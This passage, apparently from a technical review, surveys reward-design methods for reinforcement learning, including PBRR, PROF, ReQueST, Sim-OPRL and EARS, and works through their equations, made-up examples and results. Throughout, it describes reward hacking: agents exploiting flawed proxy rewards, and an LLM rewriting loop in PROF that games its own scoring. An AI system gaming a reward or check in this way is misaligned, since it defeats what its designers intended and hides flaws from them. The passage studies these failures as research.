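*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the 2025 paper that also supplied the definition of misspecification, takes the goal from the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a person has written and assume that it is mostly right. They call it the proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), leaves the proxy as it is and adds a learned correction:

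$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that takes a state, an action, and the next state as input. It starts at zero. In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward, collects preference labels on pairs of complete runs, and refits $g$.

An ordinary preference fit could change the reward far more than necessary, because many different corrections explain the same few labels. PBRR therefore sorts the pairs into $D^+$, which the proxy already ranks as the labeller does, and $D^-$, which contains all the rest. It then minimises

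$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\text{preferred run})^2\big]$$

where $g(A)$ is the total correction over run $A$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The second discourages any correction to runs that the proxy already puts in the right order. The third concerns the pairs that the proxy gets wrong. It discourages the fit from raising the reward of the preferred run, so the cheaper solution is to lower the reward of the other one.

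In a made-up example from the pandemic task, the agent's run locks the town down early and gets −10 from the proxy, which ignores political cost. A second run waits for signs of infection and gets −14. The labeller prefers the second run, but the proxy gives that choice a probability of only 0.018. Shifting the gap by 6 points in favour of the second run raises the probability to 0.88. Adding 6 to the second run's reward incurs a penalty of $36\lambda_2$, but subtracting 6 from the first run's reward incurs none.

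The label doesn't identify which of the 192 days deserved the penalty. The network has to infer that from what many rejected runs have in common, such as a tightening while hardly anyone is ill.

Lowering the rejected run's reward is the right choice if the proxy gives some bad behaviour too much reward, as in most well-known cases of reward hacking. Sometimes the proxy gives good behaviour too little reward instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shrink $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ from round to round, so the ordinary preference loss dominates once there are enough labels.

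### Which runs to compare

Each pair in PBRR contains one run from the policy trained on the current reward and one from a reference policy. The reference can be an older policy or one that imitates people, and it doesn't have to be very good. For the pandemic task, it imitates real governments' strategies.

The traffic task shows the reason for the contrast most clearly. The hacked policy blocks the on-ramp in both runs being compared, so a preference between them gives almost no information about blocking. Human-like driving gives the labeller an alternative to prefer.

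The experiments support both the new loss and the method of choosing pairs. With the same pairs but only the ordinary preference loss, performance was lower and much less stable on all four benchmarks. The fitted reward was too high for mediocre actions by the reference policy because they appeared in preferred runs. On every benchmark except traffic, the agent needed more labels to do well when the new loss was used with other ways of choosing pairs.

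### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total return lost over all rounds compared with using the best policy from the start. If the environment's dynamics are known, then with high probability

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde O\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \sqrt d + BW\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $d$ is the number of features, $W$ and $B$ are limits on the size of the weights and the feature totals, and $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. The part that matters most is $\sqrt T$. A hundred times as many rounds gives at most about ten times as much total regret, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A second theorem gives a similar bound for unknown dynamics when there are finitely many states and actions. Both match an earlier method for learning from preferences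 up to constant factors.

The theorems assume that a run's return is linear in its features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the limits $W$ and $B$ are known. The constants can also be very large. For example, $\kappa$ grows where the S-shaped curve is flat and is already about 22,000 if returns can be as large as 10.

The bound also applies to a more cautious version of the algorithm than the one in the experiments. That version keeps a set of policies that could still be the best and finds the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It uses this pair whenever the usual pair is less than $C_1$ times as informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this impractical with neural networks, so they set $C_1$ to 0 in the experiments, which switches the fallback off.

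A second proof, for the simpler version, shows that the repaired reward eventually leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. It assumes unlimited data and error-free labels from a labeller who judges runs by regret rather than return. The experiments use noisy labels based on return, so neither guarantee strictly applies to them. The second guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

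### Results and the number of labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues used, and on a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes but can also step onto a sprinkler square that makes them all look watered. They compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch, other ways of correcting the proxy, and training on the proxy while keeping the agent's behaviour close to the reference. They used three seeds per method.

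After two updates, PBRR was ahead of every alternative on three of the four benchmarks. On traffic, it was level with learning from scratch, even though that baseline had the reference policy's runs to start from. With the full budget of labels, PBRR matched or beat every other method and outperformed its reference policy on all four benchmarks. Some alternatives eventually caught up, but their performance fluctuated as more labels came in, so a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

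The number of labels a written reward can replace depends on how good the proxy is, so these results don't establish a general figure. But they show that even a reward that produces very bad behaviour can be a useful starting point. PBRR also did as well as or better than the alternatives when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference with a randomly initialised policy. On the glucose task, PBRR still performed best even though the proxy penalises good treatment too heavily because of its cost, which is the opposite of what the loss function favours.

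When the team trained agents on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the glucose task. The agents had presumably started behaving in ways that none of the labelled runs contained.

All the labels came from the true reward function, with random errors added. A person would have found the task much harder, because comparing two glucose runs means comparing two 20-day records of blood sugar and insulin, each with 5,760 five-minute steps.

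### Weights, formulas and missing terms

The three systems differ in which faults they can correct.

| System | Wrong weight | Wrong formula | Missing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment | Yes | Only if changing a number is enough | No |
| R* | Yes | Yes, by rewriting the code | Yes, if the model proposes it and the task score favours it |
| Reward repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the network's inputs contain the relevant information |

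A reward printed in the self-alignment paper illustrates the first row. The reward is for opening a drawer, and it has one term for aligning the hand with the handle and another for approaching the handle. Both terms compute the same distance, so their two weights act as a single weight, and learning the weights from rankings cannot make the reward sensitive to alignment. R* could replace the faulty term in a later rewrite.

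PBRR can add what the designer forgot, as the pandemic task requires. But its correction scores each step separately, so it can't penalise a government for changing the rules too often unless the state records earlier changes. The correction is also a neural network, so the designer can no longer read off how much one harm counts against another. A designer who has the right features and doubts only the weights would probably do better to refit them.

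Preferences can also guide changes to the reward code without being used to fit its parameters. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025), people's preferences between trained agents determine which LLM-written rewards are kept, and the language model then rewrites those. People's complaints about the agents can lead to a new reward term if the model correctly infers what they disliked.

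### Can a model notice its own omission?

In self-alignment, GPT-4 both writes the reward terms and ranks the runs, but the ranking can't reveal a forgotten term. The system describes each run in text using the variables in the reward code, so GPT-4 sees only the quantities it chose to include. The printed reward for pushing a chair uses the robot's distance from the chair, the chair's distance from the target, and collisions. If the chair tips over on the way, the description may not show it. The prompt also makes omissions more likely because it includes an instruction to minimise extra considerations.

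R* is slightly more likely to correct for a missing reward term. Its critics are separate programs, so they could use a measurement that the reward lacks, such as contact force. But their labels only adjust existing parameters, so labels that penalize rough handling would shift the weight of some related term. A later rewrite might add the missing term, but selection by task score wouldn't favor that rewrite if the score doesn't account for force.

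A model can notice that it left something out of a reward when it gets evidence from outside the reward, as GPT-5 did when it saw videos of Lee and colleagues' robot pushing the package with its torso. The evidence has to show the fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, during preparation of its benchmark, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People discovered this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered the clips again.

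In principle, PBRR works because a labeller who cares about something the designer forgot is more likely to expose the omission. The experiments simulate such a labeller with a reward function that contains the missing term. They show that PBRR can use labels that reflect the omission, but they don't show whether a person or a language model would provide them.

### What each system has to run

Self-alignment corrects the weights during a single training run, which took 16 million steps for picking up a cube and 8 million each for the cabinet door and the chair. It also needs new rollouts from the current policy for every ranking. R* trains an agent for each candidate reward, so the comparison by Li, Tan and Wang allowed it 128 training runs per task. The critics' labels reduce the work of adjusting the numbers, but R* still has to train an agent to test the adjusted reward. PBRR trains a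 policy in every round of labelling and also needs rollouts from the reference policy.

Self-alignment saves some of this effort by reusing old experience. When its training algorithm stores past steps, the system records the reward features instead of the reward itself, so after each change of weights it can recalculate the reward for every stored step without running the robot again.

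## Replacing new trials with stored data or a learned model: PROF and ReQueST

If stored steps can be given new rewards without another run, a designer with enough of them may not need to run the agent at all. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests reward code written by a language model using only stored runs. An older system, ReQueST, learns a model of the environment from stored runs, then has a person judge behaviour generated with that model. Both require records of earlier trials but avoid new ones while the designer works on the reward.

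### Scoring reward code on stored runs

PROF is for offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed log of runs. The training algorithm needs a reward for every step, but many logs don't include these rewards. Sun and colleagues assume that at least one run comes from an expert. GPT-4o writes five candidate reward functions from a description of the task, the observations and the actions.

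Eureka would now train an agent on each candidate. PROF instead checks whether the expert's run gets a higher return than the other runs in the log, and a higher return than copies of itself with random noise added. The threshold for both comparisons is

$$\theta = \begin{cases} (1+\delta)\,G_{\min} & \text{if } G_{\min} \ge 0 \\ (1-\delta)\,G_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $G_{\min}$ is the lowest return of any expert run under the candidate reward, and $\delta$ is 0.01. This puts the threshold slightly above the weakest expert run, because the log may contain other runs that are just as good. The score is the average of two shares:

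$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\#\{\text{unlabelled runs with } G \le \theta\}}{\#\{\text{unlabelled runs}\}} + \frac{\#\{\text{noisy copies with } G < \theta\}}{\#\{\text{noisy copies}\}}\right)$$

The system makes 10,000 copies of the weakest expert run and adds noise to the recorded observations and actions, at 5% of their standard deviation in that run. It leaves the last step unchanged because that step often determines whether the run succeeded.

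GPT-4o then gets the code of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates. It explains why the first is better, turns the explanation into suggestions and uses them to rewrite the first. The system repeats this to get five new candidates, adds them to the pool and scores them. After one or two rounds, it labels the log with rewards from the best function in the pool, and an offline algorithm trains the agent. The only feedback GPT-4o gets from the data is which of two programs scored higher, which is much less than Eureka's term-by-term report provides.

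### How a wrong reward can pass

Suppose a robot has to carry cups to a table, and the three experts who recorded demonstrations all happened to keep its wrist turned to 30 degrees. One candidate reward function gives points for delivered cups, and another for holding the wrist at that angle. The returns below are made up.

| Runs | Return, cup reward | Return, wrist reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three expert runs | 100, 104, 110 | 90, 92, 95 |
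| Four unlabelled runs | 40, 70, 95, 103 | 20, 35, 50, 60 |
| Four noisy copies of the first expert run | 96, 98, 99, 102 | 87, 88, 89, 90 |
| Threshold | 101 | 90.9 |
| Unlabelled runs at or below it | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Noisy copies below it | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Score | 0.75 | 1 |

The wrist reward scores higher than the cup reward, even though it is the wrong one. The cup reward loses points because it correctly ranks one unlabelled run above the weakest expert's, since that run delivered more cups. An agent free to explore could earn the full wrist reward by standing still with its wrist turned.

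The noisy copies are a weak safeguard against this. PROF adds noise only to the recorded numbers, so a noisy copy doesn't show the consequences of a clumsy action, such as a cup falling, and it may be physically impossible. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) also uses noise to produce worse runs, but it adds the noise to the agent's actions during the run, so the recording includes their consequences.

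The tolerance also counts ties as wins for the expert. A constant reward of 1 per step therefore gets a perfect score if no stored run is longer than the expert's. A language model is unlikely to write that reward, but the example shows that a high score guarantees little about a reward's quality.

The score can also fail to distinguish between different weights. If the middling run of the three lockdown runs from the start of this reference is the expert's, every weight on critical illness from −3 to −16 ranks it first, so all of these weights do equally well on the stored runs. A preference label can compare two runs that are both worse than the expert's. For example, if a labeller prefers the strict run to the open one, the label favours weights more negative than about −5.

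### PROF's results

Sun and colleagues used 23 logs from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, and removed the rewards. Nine logs record simulated robots that walk, hop or run, six record a robot in a maze, and eight record a robot hand doing jobs such as opening a door. Each task had one expert run. The table gives total scores. For each log, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. All agents trained with the same offline algorithm, IQL.

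| Source of the reward | Walking (9 logs) | Maze (6 logs) | Hand (8 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 |
| OTR | 675.8 | 384.0 | 122.2 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 |
| PROF | 724.8 | 409.4 | 150.1 |

OTR and SEABO reward steps that resemble the expert's. PROF leads SEABO by 1 to 1.5 points per log on the walking and maze tasks, but the standard deviations are often larger than that. On the hand tasks, Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 102% over the benchmark's own reward. Nearly half of that gain comes from one log on which the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 out of 100.

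The experiments also used information that a designer without access to the environment wouldn't have. The team picked the expert run by its true return, or in the maze by whether it reached the goal. They also rescaled the rewards on a few tasks to improve performance. The published totals use one round of rewriting for walking and two for the rest, the settings that did best when the trained agents ran in the environment. With two rounds on every task, PROF totals 1,278.6 over all 23 logs and SEABO totals 1,267.7, a difference of less than 1%.

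A third round lowered PROF's total to 1,235.0. The agents performed worse even though the top score in the pool had not fallen, since it can't fall from one round to the next. In one walking task, the third-round reward penalised changes in the height and angle of the robot's torso and had optional inputs for a goal position and a previous action, which the environment never supplies. It still scored higher than the earlier versions. Sun and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the rewriting step exploits the score.

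The better reward from the first round also has grounding errors. A term labelled as progress in position subtracts one speed from another. The prompt gave 1.0 as the upper limit for a healthy torso height, but the simulator's code allows 2.0, so the reward penalises some healthy postures. Agents trained on it still scored 82.4, compared with 73.8 for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. The term for forward speed is probably large enough to outweigh these mistakes.

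Offline training may also hide flaws in a reward function. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark logs agents do well even when the reward is zero everywhere or is the true reward with its sign reversed. Offline algorithms are cautious about behaviour that the log doesn't cover, so they can produce a sensible agent from a log of mostly sensible behaviour, whatever the reward. An agent trained offline on the wrist reward could also do well, since the runs with a turned wrist are the ones in which experts deliver cups. Rewards do matter on at least some of these logs, though. UDS, a baseline that gives every unlabelled step the lowest reward, totals only 495.1 on the walking tasks.

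### ReQueST: labels for behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed ReQueST so that a person could find the faults in a reward before any agent acted on it. The system first collects runs without a person involved, which in the experiments it did by taking random actions. From these runs it learns a generative model that predicts how a run starts and how each action changes the state. It then uses the model to synthesise hypothetical runs, and the person labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed value, such as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, and the reward for a step is the average of these values weighted by the predicted probabilities.

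In every round, the system synthesises one run for each of four criteria:

- **Uncertainty:** the four networks disagree as much as possible about the labels.
- **High predicted reward:** the run is what an agent would do if it trained on the current reward. If the user marks it as bad or merely neutral, the label closes a loophole.
- **Low predicted reward:** the run goes where the networks predict danger, which adds examples of unsafe states that ordinary runs rarely contain.
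- **Novelty:** the run is as different as possible from those the user has already labelled.

The search for a run $\tau$ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the criteria and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the run under the generative model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the run realistic. With $\lambda = 0$ the search can go anywhere, including to situations that the user can't make sense of.

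ReQueST's best-known result comes from a small navigation task in which an agent has to reach a goal in a square and avoid a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but after deployment it starts in the upper right, close to it. Two baselines learned from labels on real runs from the training starting position, one using a policy that pursued the current reward and the other using random actions. Neither learned to detect any unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of deployments. ReQueST's learned reward detected all the unsafe states, and its agents never entered the trap.

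The labels also fixed a loophole. The initial demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, so the networks predicted even higher reward further in that direction, and the first high-reward queries were in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, and later high-reward queries were at the goal.

But the task almost guaranteed this outcome. Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rule by hand instead of learning it. Each query was a single step from the start to any point in the square, with $\lambda = 0$, even though the real agent can move only 0.01 per step. ReQueST could therefore get labels anywhere in the square, while the baselines could get them only for the parts they visited. The user was also simulated by a program that knew the true reward. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes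 worse.

A car-racing game is a fairer test, because the system learned its model from images of random driving and each query was 50 steps long. ReQueST again beat both baselines. The low-reward queries mattered most, since they showed the car leaving the road. Only realistic queries worked well in this game, so they could not stray as far from the system's data as they could in the square.

### What the learned model costs

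Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the method with real people. An agent had to eat up to three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback by watching synthesised clips and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

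The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained with a standard algorithm on the true reward ate all three, but even in its best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls over all of training, and all of them were the contractors' mistakes. Leaving the runs with falls out of the data made no significant difference to safety. The contractors had marked positions near the edge as bad, so the agent could avoid the edge without a model of what happens beyond it.

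That wouldn't work for every danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between safe and broken. They also had to add a reward bonus by hand for making an apple disappear, because the curves tracked the distance to the nearest apple and the best policy would otherwise have been to walk up to one and stay there.

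### Preferences between simulated runs

ReQueST collects labels for single steps, but the same idea works with pairs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) presents MoP-RL, which takes its pairs from the runs the agent simulates while planning inside a learned model. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), comes closest to a controlled comparison of stored and simulated runs.

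Sim-OPRL fits several models of the environment to a log. It then finds policies that would be best under some reward consistent with the labels so far, picks the two whose comparison is most uncertain, runs both in the learned model, and collects a label for which run is better. The alternatives were OPRL, which picks uncertain pairs from the log, and PbOP, which can run policies in the real environment. The table gives the average number of labels each method needed to get within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale of 100.

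| Task | Pairs from the log (OPRL) | Pairs from a learned model (Sim-OPRL) | Pairs from the environment (PbOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial task | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated runs were more informative than stored runs on every task, because the method can query policies that might be the best, while many stored runs are poor. Real runs were better still on four of the five tasks, and for sepsis, using the learned model tripled the number of labels needed. PbOP also benefits from real runs because each one gives it more information about the environment.

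Labels can't make up for a poor log, either. If errors in the learned model cause a loss of $\epsilon_T$ and the target is a total loss of at most $\epsilon$, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20, a loss of 10 from model errors requires four times as many labels as a perfect model would, and a loss of 19 requires 400 times as many. Pace and colleagues found the same pattern in the small artificial task, where a smaller log, or one from worse policies, required more labels. A log of only optimal runs was also a problem because it had too little variety to learn preferences from.

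*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) introduces DROPJ, a method meant to shorten the labelling. ReQueST and MoP-RL make the user wait while the system retrains and searches for the next query. With DROPJ, the user spends a few minutes driving and crashing a car inside the learned model, then compares pairs of clips from that session and gives a reason for each choice. In experiments with real users, this greatly reduced computation, and the reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer, though sometimes performance or another aspect of safety got worse.

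The user's reason for preferring a clip changes the label $y$ in the cross-entropy loss. An ordinary preference might be labeled 0.75, and a preference given because the other clip is unsafe might be labeled 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the returns differ by about 1.1, while the loss for a label of 1 keeps falling as the preferred clip's return pulls further ahead. This lets the user indicate that an accident is much worse than a slow lap, which a plain choice between two clips doesn't convey.

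### No new trials, or no data at all

These methods need different things before they start, and they behave differently where the data runs out.

| Method | Needed in advance | Source of the judgement | Outside the stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | A log, with at least one expert run | The expert's behaviour | No test of the reward; offline training avoids unfamiliar behaviour |
| ReQueST | Runs that cover the environment well enough to fit a model | A person who labels simulated steps | The person can judge new situations if the model predicts them sensibly |
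| Sim-OPRL | A log good enough to fit a model | A labeller who compares simulated runs | The method penalises behaviour on which its models disagree |

A hospital with years of treatment records could use any of these without a new experiment on patients, although ReQueST and Sim-OPRL would also need someone who can judge a simulated treatment. The pandemic task is harder. Suppose the only records come from towns that never went beyond stage 2. PROF couldn't check how a reward ranks runs at stage 4, and a learned model's estimate of how many infections stage 4 prevents would be a guess. ReQueST could still show a labeller a simulated strict lockdown, but its hospital numbers would depend on that guess.

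Someone also has to collect the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that preference learning needs varied runs, including bad ones, which are often too dangerous to collect on purpose. A learned model doesn't remove the need to collect data, because training one usually takes a lot of real data. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, a recent model of this kind, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then also needed data from robots.

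A method that needs no new interaction still relies on data from past trials, so it should not be confused with one that needs no interaction data and can be used before anyone has run a trial. In the second case, the labeller can compare only imagined trajectories, which are feature totals that come from neither a run nor a learned model.

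## How EARS learns reward weights without running the environment

Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS) gets all its preference labels from imagined trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced it in September 2026, in the same paper that gives the pandemic reward in full. EARS starts from short descriptions of the task and of what the agent can observe, and produces a linear reward, $r = w \cdot \phi$. Language models write the features $\phi$, and the preference labels determine the weights $w$. No agent runs, so EARS needs neither Eureka's simulator nor the earlier runs that PROF and ReQueST depend on.

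### From a task description to features

In the first stage, two instances of Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro talk to each other, following a fixed graph of prompts. One plays the stakeholder, the person or group whose goals count, and the other plays a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have in the task, drop any that can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write each of the rest as a Python function that scores a single step. The prompt specifies a "small set" of objectives but no target number. For the lockdown task, the paper's examples are the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the current rules, and hospital capacity.

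EARS also uses language models to estimate the range of each feature's total over a whole run. The stakeholder model gives a range for one step, and another call to the model scales it up. If a feature lies between $a$ and $b$ at each step and a run has $H$ steps, the total lies between $Ha$ and $Hb$. For example, a share of the population is between 0 and 1 each day, so its total over the 192 days of the pandemic task gets a range of 0 to 192. A flag for the patient's death in the glucose task shouldn't be scaled this way, because a run has 5,760 steps but the patient can die only once. The model is supposed to leave the range of such flags at 0 to 1.

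### Imagined runs and a two-feature limit

In the second stage, EARS creates imagined trajectories by drawing a total for each feature uniformly from its guessed range. It picks a pair, has the labeller choose the better one, adds the choice to the data and repeats. The labeller can be a person or a language model given a written statement of the goals. If it is a language model, EARS queries it three times for each pair and takes the majority answer.

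Many of the imagined trajectories could never happen. Earlier methods for learning linear weights tried to avoid this. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a search for informative pairs limited to feasible starting states and actions, and *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows people only trajectories that are optimal for some candidate reward, so that the trajectories look realistic. Both need a model of how the environment behaves, which EARS doesn't have.

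EARS limits how complicated a comparison can be by letting the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features and setting all the other features to zero in both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this rule because they guessed it would make labelling easier, and there is good evidence that it does for people. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) asked 3,320 people to choose between pairs of health states, each described by five attributes such as pain and mobility. When three of the five attributes were the same in both states, choices were 30% more consistent and the share of people who gave up during the questions fell from 13.7% to 9.6%. But the overlapping attributes in that study had ordinary values, while a zero in EARS can be strange. For example, a question about insulin could describe patients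 whose blood sugar adds up to zero over 20 days, which may influence the answer.

### Two labels and a ratio

Suppose the labeller's true reward for a lockdown policy is −10 times the critical total minus 0.1 times the severity total. This is the simpler pandemic reward without its small term for changing the rules. The critical total is the sum of each day's share of people in critical condition. The severity total is the sum of each day's $(s/4)^{1.5}$, where $s$ is the stage of the lockdown that day. A day at the strictest stage, $s = 4$, adds 1.

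| Imagined trajectory | Critical total | Severity total | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | −24 |
| B | 1 | 120 | −22 |
| D | 1 | 150 | −25 |

In A, the rules are fairly loose, and about 1% of the town is critically ill on an average day, which is just enough to fill the hospital. B and D have much stricter rules and half as much illness.

EARS doesn't know the true weights. Call the penalties $c$ per unit of critical total and $v$ per unit of severity total. The labeller prefers B to A, so B must have the lower total penalty:

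$$c + 120v < 2c + 40v \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 80v$$

This label alone doesn't even establish that lockdowns are bad, since it also fits a $v$ of zero or below. The labeller then prefers A to D:

$$2c + 40v < c + 150v \quad\Rightarrow\quad c < 110v$$

Both conditions can hold only if $c$ and $v$ are positive, so two labels are enough to show that illness and lockdowns both count against a policy. They also show that the ratio of the two weights is between 80 and 110, a range that includes the true ratio of 100.

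That is already enough to rank the strict, middling and open lockdown runs from the start of this reference, because any ratio from about 53 to 161 puts them in the right order. It isn't enough for closer decisions. With a ratio of 85, the reward would rise if critical illness went up by one unit and severity fell by 90, although the labeller counts the first change as 10 worse and the second as only 9 better.

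### Fitting weights to labels without noise

EARS can treat each label as a hard constraint, as in the example. It then looks for weights that satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B) &\ge \epsilon && \text{for every label } A \succ B\\
w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B) &= 0 && \text{for every tie}\\
-1 \le w_i &\le 1 && \text{for every feature } i
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that free software solves quickly. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same idea on stored runs in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. They warn that a reward of zero everywhere can satisfy labels of this kind, since it never puts the worse run strictly ahead. The small gap $\epsilon$, which is 0.0001 in EARS, rules that out. The weights are limited because multiplying them all by a large number would otherwise satisfy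 any gap. Finally, EARS rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which would turn the true weights into −0.990 and −0.0099. This doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

The program doesn't single out a best solution. Ratios of 81 and 109 both satisfy the two labels, and the solver can return either. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that puts an expert's behaviour furthest ahead of poor behaviour, but EARS has no expert runs. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the remaining weights as its estimate. EARS could do the same without new data.

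Hard constraints also make labelling mistakes more serious. If the labeller had wrongly preferred A to B, the ratio would have to be below 80, and no later labels could make 100 possible again. Carelessly calling A and B equal is worse, because it fixes the ratio at exactly 80. If the labeller also calls A and D equal, the ratio has to be 110 as well, and only zero weights satisfy both. Kim and colleagues handle contradictory labels by allowing each constraint to fail by up to a chosen amount, but the program in EARS has no such allowance.

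### Fitting weights to noisy labels

The alternative is the Bradley–Terry fit with the cross-entropy loss. In this model, a labeller with the true weights prefers B to A 88% of the time and A to D 73% of the time. Each label therefore shifts the estimate instead of ruling out part of the range, and correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. However, EARS needs more labels to estimate the ratio with the same confidence.

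Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the linear program when a language model gives the labels, arguing that the Bradley–Terry model was made to describe people. But a language model can also give inconsistent answers, which is presumably why they ask it three times.

### Which pair to label next

Random pairs would waste most of the labels. Suppose both totals have a guessed range of 0 to 192 and the true ratio is 100. The difference in critical illness then decides the comparison in all but about one random pair in 300. After the labels on A, B and D, only about one pair in 900 can further narrow the range of possible ratios. Imagined trajectories are very easy to generate, so EARS draws many of them and picks the pair on which the candidate rewards disagree most.

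With the linear program, the candidates are all the weights that satisfy the labels so far. For each pair, EARS finds the smallest and largest difference in return that any of these weights gives:

$$\ell = \min_w\, w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B), \qquad u = \max_w\, w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)$$

$$f_{\text{LP}} = \begin{cases} u-\ell & \text{if } \ell \text{ and } u \text{ have opposite signs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

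If the signs match, every remaining candidate ranks the pair the same way, so a correct label would add nothing and the pair scores zero. If they differ, the score is the size of the disagreement. When all the pairs score zero, EARS uses $u - \ell$ instead and still requests a label.

A large disagreement doesn't always make a useful question. Here are three imagined trajectories that EARS could compare with A after the first two labels.

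| Compared with A | Ratio at which the two are equal | Score | Ratios left after a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 100) | 60 | 0 | 80 to 110 |
| (1, 135) | 95 | 0.32 | 95 to 110 |
| (1, 149) | 109 | 0.37 | 80 to 109 |

The third question scores higher than the second, even though the second cuts the range in half and the third barely changes it. This is because the score grows with the difference in severity and doesn't depend on where the question falls in the range. Choosing questions by this score reliably avoids those that are already settled, but doesn't necessarily pick the one that would narrow the range the most.

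Market researchers have long used a method that treats the possible weights as a many-sided shape and chooses each question to cut the shape roughly in half. Wei and colleagues point out that this method is not guaranteed to close in on the true weights, because successive cuts can be nearly parallel. Their own version asks questions in rounds, with all the cuts in a round at right angles to one another. For five features, each round has four questions and reduces the largest possible error by at least 13%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 64 questions at worst. This assumes that every answer is correct, and the questions may vary all the features at once. EARS forbids such questions to make them easier for the labeller, and it has no comparable guarantee.

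With noisy labels, EARS trains ten small neural networks on the data and measures how much their predictions vary:

$$f_{\text{ENN}} = \operatorname{Var}_i\big[P_i(A \succ B)\big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that network $i$ predicts. The variance is 0.16 if half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, and zero if they all predict 0.5.

This avoids a known problem with choosing questions by uncertainty. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined volume removal, a popular measure that favours questions whose answers would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. They proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the best possible score. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and nobody can tell the difference. They recommend questions that the person can answer confidently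 but whose answers the robot can't predict. The variance among the ten networks is high only when individual networks make confident, conflicting predictions, so it favours the same kind of question.

The ten networks can represent nonlinear relationships between features and reward, but the final reward is linear. Their predictions may therefore differ because of relationships that the final fit can't represent.

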